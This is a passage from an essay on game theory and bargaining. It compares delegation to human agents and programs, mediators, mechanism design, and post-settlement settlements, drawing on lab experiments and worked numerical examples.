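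The researchers varied how the firms met. In one version the same two firms competed throughout, with four output decisions a year. In another the firms changed opponents each year but still made four decisions. The last version also changed opponents, but had only one decision a year. In theory, every owner should choose the bonus in all three. Few did:

| Version | Owners' choices of the sales bonus |
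|---|---|
| Same opponent, four decisions a year | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| New opponent each year, four decisions | 29 of 180 (16.1%) |
| New opponent each year, one decision | 48 of 180 (26.7%) |

Owners in the first two versions chose the bonus less often over time. In the last five years of the second version, no owner chose it.

The managers' behaviour explains much of this. When only one manager had a bonus, that manager should have made 28 units and the other should have cut back to 16. Instead, the one with the bonus made less than 28, and the other made far more than 16. If the manager without a bonus stays at 20 while the other makes 28, the price is 12 and the owner who paid the bonus earns 336, instead of the 400 from ordinary competition. Huck and colleagues conclude that the owners were right to avoid the bonus, given how the managers played.

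This fits Oesterheld and Conitzer's doubt that people will always yield to a commitment that exploits them. Some managers may instead have failed to work out their best reply, but an owner loses money on the bonus either way.

### Experiments with bargaining agents

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play the Ultimatum game through delegates. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer for them, whether delegation was required or optional. A proposer already commits by making a final offer, so the delegate did not serve as a commitment device. Huck and colleagues, summarizing the experiment, suggest that responders may be less willing to punish a proposer when rejecting the offer also hurts the delegate.

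Responders didn't benefit in the same way. When a responder used a delegate and the proposer couldn't observe the arrangement, the responder's share fell, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer. By Koçkesen and Ok's reasoning, a proposer should instead expect a hired agent to be tough. That reasoning holds only if the proposer asks why the responder would have paid for an agent, and the proposers in this experiment don't seem to have done so. A principal who relies on a secret contract may therefore look weaker than one with no agent.

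Agents can also reduce the total that the two sides share. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, asked why real negotiations often break down when people who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always find an efficient deal. They proposed that real negotiations break down more often because agents usually conduct them. In their experiment, bargaining through agents was substantially less efficient than bargaining between the principals.

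### How people differ from programs

A parliament can publish its commission's contract, just as principals in a program game show each other their programs, but it can't easily prove that no other contract exists. Suppose both commissions in the Demand Game would play the mixed equilibrium, so that each country expects a payoff of 1 under the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). If Aliceland secretly rewards its commission for always demanding the desert, Aliceland's average payoff rises to 11/6, or about 1.83. Bobbesia's falls to 1/6, below the 5/6 it would have had without any SPI.

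Fershtman and Judd suggest that rivals can sometimes learn about hidden incentives. Managers' contracts usually last a long time, so rivals who deal with each other repeatedly should come to know what the other side rewards. An owner can also hire someone who is already known to be aggressive. Neither helps much in a single dispute over a desert.

Unlike a program, a human delegate has a salary to protect and may have other interests that conflict with the principal's. Economists who study principals and agents usually try to deal with such conflicts, but Oesterheld and Conitzer assume them away. In law, *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* describes the dominant view that lawyers prolong and escalate disputes in ways that enrich their profession but not their clients. A lawyer who earns more from a long dispute doesn't treat a harmless substitute for litigation as equivalent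 to litigation, because the substitute may end the fees sooner.

An agent who is loyal to the principal can cause trouble too. Suppose Aliceland's commission cares about its country as well as its pay, and gives the country's real payoff half as much weight as the payoff in its contract. In the original game, the two agree, so its loyalty only rescales its payoffs. In the unarmed game, the contract values a clash between the leaders at −5, but the commission knows that the clash is really worth 1 to Aliceland. After the same rescaling, it values the clash at

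(−5 + ½ × 1) / (1 + ½) = −3.

The commission therefore fears a clash less than it feared war. If both commissions do, each demands the desert with probability 1/4 instead of 1/6 in the mixed equilibrium, and each country still gets 1 on average. But if only Aliceland's commission is this loyal, the two games are no longer isomorphic, and Bobbesia may lose from the change. Aliceland could correct this by lowering the contract's payoff for a clash to −8, but it would have to know how much weight the commission gives to the country, and Bobbesia would have to believe it.

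The scaffold for language models in the previous section avoids this problem by hiding from the model that a threat is harmless. Parliaments can't hide this from a commission whose instructions are public. A program that follows a fixed rule doesn't need this protection because it has no feelings about the outcome, but it can't exercise judgement in situations its author didn't foresee.

The pay itself need not be expensive. Fershtman and Judd note that only the manager's incentive at the margin affects the decision, so an owner can set the fixed part of the salary just high enough to attract the manager. Aliceland could pay its commission $60,000 plus $10,000 for each point in the payment table:

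| Outcome for Aliceland's commission | Points | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5 | $10,000 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0 | $60,000 |
| Both refrain | 1 | $70,000 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2 | $80,000 |

The agent never has to pay back any commission, which also avoids turning gains into losses. If the agent would have earned the same amounts under the original instructions, the agent's attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because each outcome pays exactly what the corresponding outcome would have paid.

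A human agent can also be sued or lose their reputation for breaking a contract, which gives them a reason to follow the agreed instructions even after the principal changes its mind. A program has no money or reputation of its own to lose, so anyone it harms has to pursue its owner. But the law can also stop people from making useful commitments, for example if a court refuses to enforce a contract that rewards a manager for a rival's profits.

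### Which improvements a person could carry out

Human agents can most easily carry out improvements that depend on visible actions. If Alice the lawyer has promised not to use loopholes, she can hire a colleague to negotiate on the same terms, and Bob can check the finished contract. A token game also works if the agents receive a share of their principals' real payoffs, because everyone can see which tokens they choose and what happens afterwards.

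Changed instructions, and token games with assigned payoffs, need more trust. A person can follow the payment table above, but the other side has to know that no secret agreement cancels it. The two parliaments could have a single outside body hold the money and pay both commissions. Commission members could still receive a private bonus, although an auditor who can inspect their finances might find it.

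Renegotiation is harder because the agents have to establish what would have happened by default. Two drivers could each give a notary a sealed note of their default, and the notary would tell both to swerve if both had written "dare". As with any revealed default, the drivers must write their notes before they know that a crash will become harmless. The method also fails if the default depends on an agent's judgement during the negotiation, because a notary can't simulate a lawyer to find the default the way one program can simulate another.

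A contract can give a person something like a surrogate goal. In the threat game, Bob could hire a manager and deduct 1% of his business losses from the manager's bonus. The manager then loses $3 if they leave the market, or $10 if they refuse and Alice runs the ads. Bob adds a clause that also deducts $10 if the manager refuses and Alice burns $100 of her own money.

The bonus now gives the manager the same reason to give in to either threat. But if the ads could also cost the manager their job, the manager will still fear the ads more. Bob also has good reason to refund the $10 privately after Alice burns her money, since he has lost nothing. If Alice expects the refund, she will threaten to run the ads instead.

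## Human mediators: proposals without enforcement

An agent acts for one side, whereas a human mediator works with both sides and acts for neither. The mediator carries messages, hears each party in private and drafts proposals, but the parties still make their own moves. A game mediator instead makes the moves for everyone who signs and does not have to talk to anyone.

Talk alone can still prevent a crash in Chicken. Suppose a mediator picks one of three plans at random and tells each driver only their own part:

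| Plan | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 5/7 | 3, 3 |
| Only driver 1 dares | 1/7 | 5, 1 |
| Only driver 2 dares | 1/7 | 1, 5 |

A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so she obeys. If she is told to swerve, there is a 1/6 chance that the other driver will dare. At that probability, swerving is exactly as good as daring, so she has no reason to disobey. The drivers never crash, and each gets 3 on average instead of the 8/3 from the mixed equilibrium.

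The plan depends on secrecy, because driver 1 would always dare if she knew that the mediator had told driver 2 to swerve. A game mediator can make both cars swerve every time, so it doesn't need secrecy.

### Getting honest reports

A mediator often also needs to know what each party wants. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes a trustworthy mediator who receives a confidential report from each person and then recommends an action to each of them. The mediator's plan is incentive-compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and follow the recommendations.

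According to the revelation principle, such plans can achieve anything that people could achieve in equilibrium under any other procedure. Suppose people would lie to each other in some other negotiation. A mediator can instead ask them for the truth, work out what lies they would have told and what they would then have done, and recommend those actions. Anyone who could gain by lying to this mediator could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original negotiation. We can therefore find the limits of bargaining by studying only honest plans.

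In Myerson's example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each person's two possible values are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. Trade can benefit both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

A mediator might recommend a price halfway between the two reported values. But a seller who values the item at $0 would do better by claiming $80. If she is honest, she gains $10 from a $20 buyer or $50 from a $100 buyer, an average of $30. If she claims $80, she loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45.

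The mediator can make honesty worthwhile by sometimes refusing to recommend a good trade:

| Reported values (seller, buyer) | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| $0, $100 | Trade at $50 |
| $0, $20 | Trade at $20 with probability 5/6 |
| $80, $100 | Trade at $80 with probability 5/6 |
| $80, $20 | No trade |

The seller with a value of $0 now gets $33.33 on average whether she is honest or claims $80. Among plans that treat both sides alike, this one makes trade as likely as possible, but a beneficial trade still fails with probability 1/12. The mediator also has to keep each side's report secret from the other. If the seller knew that the buyer had reported $100, she would claim $80 and get $66.67 on average instead of $50.

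### The limit on efficient trade

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that the problem is general. Suppose the seller's and buyer's values are private and independent, and each could lie anywhere in a continuous range. If the ranges overlap, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The theorem assumes that both traders care only about their average gain, that either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and that no outsider subsidises them.

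Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. The average gain is $14.06, compared with $16.67 if every good trade went ahead. An outsider could make all the good trades possible with a subsidy of at least $16.67, which equals the average gain from those trades going ahead.

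In this case, the buyer and seller can reach the limit without a mediator. In a game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson, both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 25, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 8.33. If the seller's value is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they miss a trade worth $20. But they trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and no mediator could do better on average.

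The theorem can fail when only a few values are possible. If the object is worth $1 or $4 to the seller and $0 or $3 to the buyer, a fixed price of $2 leads to a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

### When a mediator does as well as an arbitrator

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, found that arbitration prevents no more conflict than mediation in their model, even though only an arbitrator can enforce a decision. In the model, two sides dispute a resource that shrinks if they fight, and each side privately knows whether it is strong or weak.

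Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the model with a resource worth 100 that shrinks to 70 in a war. Equally strong sides split the 70, while a strong side takes all of it from a weak one. If half of all sides are strong, a strong side expects 52.5 from war and won't agree in advance to an equal split. The most peaceful plans are:

| Reports | Arbitrator | Mediator |
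|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 62.5–37.5 | 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise war | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise war |

The arbitrator's plan and the mediator's plan both keep the peace 87.5% of the time. The arbitrator's 62.5–37.5 decision reveals that one side is weak. The strong side would then rather fight for 70, but the arbitrator can prevent this. A mediator can't, so the mediator sometimes proposes 50–50 instead, which doesn't reveal that the opponent is weak. When a strong side receives this proposal, its opponent is strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. Fighting is worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 on average, the same as accepting, so the strong side has no reason to refuse.

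The threat of war between two strong sides discourages bluffing. A weak side gets 43.75 on average whether it is honest or claims to be strong.

This kind of mediation is not a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on war, because a strong side sometimes accepts 50 when it could have won 70 by fighting. A strong side's average payoff is 52.5, the same as from war, while a weak side's average rises from 17.5 to 43.75.

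The result requires the mediator to keep the reports confidential and to commit to walking away in some cases. The second condition is hard to meet, because two strong sides would each rather take 50 than fight for 35. Hörner and colleagues also assume that the mediator is neutral, has no information of their own and wants only to minimize the chance of war. If an arbitrator can't commit to walking away, no arbitration plan would be acceptable to both sides. A mediator without this commitment may do no better than direct talks.

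The mediator's advantage over direct talks also comes from concealment. Without it, the chance of peace in this example falls to 80%. If only a third of sides are strong, the best mediator conceals nothing, and direct talks could in theory do equally well. Hörner and colleagues mention that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for mediation when the private information concerned the cost of war instead of the chance of winning.

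### Testing the mediator

Casella and colleagues had 144 people, mostly students, play this game in 12 sessions. In one part, the players sent messages directly to each other. In another, they reported to a computer that followed the mediator's plan, which everyone could see on a screen. They also took turns as human mediators, who could propose what they liked and had no published plan. When half the players were strong, the results were:

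| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Disputes that ended peacefully | 57% | 50% | 55% |

The computer made weak players more honest but didn't produce more peace. When a third of players were strong, the peace rates were 49%, 40% and 46%. Across both versions, human mediators did significantly worse than direct talks. The mediators were untrained, and because they were anonymous, they couldn't build a reputation for walking away, so their results may be weak evidence about professionals.

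The computer's plan failed for two main reasons. Weak players who claimed to be strong made the computer refuse mediation more often, and strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of its 50–50 proposals.

Rejecting these proposals was reasonable. The plan leaves a strong player exactly indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting, so any lying by weak players makes fighting the better choice. If 10% of weak players claim to be strong, fighting is worth about 50.3 to a strong player, even if all the other strong players accept equal splits. In theory, every strong player should then reject equal splits, so a small difference in one player's payoff can cause much more conflict. Even if everyone is honest, there is a second equilibrium in which strong players reject equal splits and the chance of peace is only about 56%.

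Casella and colleagues also describe an experiment by Blume and colleagues in which only one side had private information. Mediation led to more honesty and moderately higher payoffs.

Outside the laboratory, mediation is common. Hörner and colleagues cite data showing that mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those from 1990 onwards. These figures don't show how many wars the mediators prevented, because the parties in mediated crises may differ from those in other crises.

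The mediator's approach may matter too. *Settlements and Resolutions* describes a 1994 study by Kressel and colleagues that compared divorce mediators who tried to solve the couple's problems with those who concentrated on getting a settlement. Couples with problem-solving mediators reached agreements that better combined both sides' interests, and had better long-term relationships. The study compared styles of mediation, so it doesn't show how the couples would have done without a mediator.

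### Improving a deal after signing

The closest human practice to an SPI is the post-settlement settlement, which Raiffa (1985) proposed in *Post-settlement settlements*. After the parties sign a deal, a mediator looks for another that both prefer, and either party can insist on keeping the original. In a simpler version, which Weiss describes in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, the parties pause before carrying out the deal and ask each other whether they can improve it.

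Suppose a builder and a client negotiate the completion date and the length of the guarantee. Getting their own way on each issue is worth the following points, and meeting halfway is worth half as many:

| | Builder | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Completion date | 60 | 20 |
| Guarantee | 20 | 60 |

A builder and a client are negotiating a date and a guarantee. They meet halfway on both issues and sign a contract worth 40 to each. A mediator then asks each of them privately which issue matters more, and proposes the date the builder wants and the guarantee the client wants, which would be worth 60 to each. If either refuses, the signed contract stands.

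As with an SPI, neither party can end up worse off than under the default. The default is also written down, so the parties don't have to assume anything about how people play equivalent games. But the method can't help parties who never reach a first deal, and the SPIs in Chicken and the Demand Game are meant to make that kind of conflict less harmful.

The selection problem remains, because the efficient improvements range from about 67 points for the builder and 40 for the client to 40 for the builder and about 67 for the client. Each party can try to get a larger share by exaggerating how much the signed contract is worth to them. If both claim that it is worth 62 points, the mediator will find no improvement, and they will keep a contract worth 40 to each.

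### How a second stage changes the first

Parties who expect a mediator to improve their deal may bargain differently to begin with. Suppose the builder and the client can each be firm or flexible. If only one is firm, that party gets their own way on the issue they care about less, and the two meet halfway on the other. If both are firm, they reach no deal. The mediator later finds an efficient deal that gives each the same number of extra points:

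| First stage | Signed deal (builder, client) | Improved deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | 40, 40 | 60, 60 |
| Only the builder is firm | 50, 10 | 70, 30 |
| Only the client is firm | 10, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Both firm | 0, 0 (no deal) | 0, 0 (no deal) |

Both versions have the structure of Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium without a second stage, each party is firm half the time, so talks break down 25% of the time. If they expect the second stage, each is firm a quarter of the time, and the chance of a breakdown falls to about 6%. The second stage makes a deal worth more but leaves a breakdown as bad as before, so both have more to lose by being firm. Their average payoffs rise from 25 to 52.5.

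The effect is different if the mediator can also arrange a late deal after a breakdown. Suppose that deal is worth 35 to each party. Being firm would then be better whatever the other party did (35 instead of 30 if the other was firm, 70 instead of 60 if not), so both would always be firm and get 35. This moral hazard also affects renegotiation programs. Raiffa's method avoids it here because it improves only signed deals.

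Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, found that a settlement rule encouraged people to take aggressive bargaining positions. In their 40-round experiment, the parties submitted sealed bids, and an algorithm settled the dispute if the bids were close enough. The result supports the worry that people concede less when they expect a third party to close the gap, although the experiment didn't test post-settlement settlements.

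### Why few negotiators try again

People often decline the chance to improve a deal. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* reports preliminary results from 605 two-party negotiations. Only 20.8% of the negotiators who had reached an inefficient compromise entered a post-settlement phase to try to improve it.

Many negotiators may not know about post-settlement settlements. *Truth 23. Postsettlement settlements*, a chapter of advice for negotiators, reports that its author had never met a businessperson who had heard of them. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because people in experiments are often unwilling to improve a compromise even when prompted. *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* (Kersten and Mallory, 1998) argues that there are many possible reasons and that the type of experiment may affect the results. For example, a negotiator might care about finishing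 quickly or staying on good terms, which a points table leaves out. Agreeing to reopen the deal could also reveal that she would have accepted less.

Parties could avoid this reluctance by committing to the second stage before they start. They would then certainly expect it, so its effect on the first stage would matter more.

### One draft for both sides

A mediator can also look for improvements before anyone signs. With a single negotiating text, the mediator writes one draft and asks each side what is wrong with it, instead of asking for rival proposals. The mediator revises the draft after each round of criticism and finally asks both sides to accept or reject it.

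In the builder's case, the mediator's first draft might set both the date and the guarantee halfway between the two sides' positions. The builder objects most strongly to the date and the client to the guarantee, so the mediator can improve the draft for both without asking either for a points table. But they have no signed contract to fall back on, so if either rejects the final draft, they have no deal.

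American mediators used this method with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. Hörner and colleagues cite the same negotiations as an example of shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator meets each side privately. But they point out that states such as the US are neither neutral nor powerless when they mediate. Camp David therefore isn't evidence of what a mediator could achieve through drafting and confidentiality alone.

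### Choosing between a person and a program

The two kinds of mediator have different strengths:

| | Game mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Uses only what its rule asks for | Can ask follow-up questions and hide one side's answers from the other |
| Trust | The parties can inspect the rule | The parties must trust the mediator's discretion and neutrality |
| Enforcement | Plays for everyone who signs | Can only recommend |
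| Adaptability | Handles only cases its author foresaw | Can add new issues and redraft |
| Knowledge of the default | Its author must predict it, or the rule must obtain it from the parties | Must rely on what the parties say, unless they have already signed a deal |

The parties could remove some of the differences between a human mediator and a program by using both. In Casella and colleagues' experiment, the computer carried out its threat to walk away every time, which a person who wants to make peace may find difficult. A program could therefore receive the confidential reports and decide whether to walk away, while a person drafts the proposals. The program would still need honest reports, and the limit on efficient trade would still apply.
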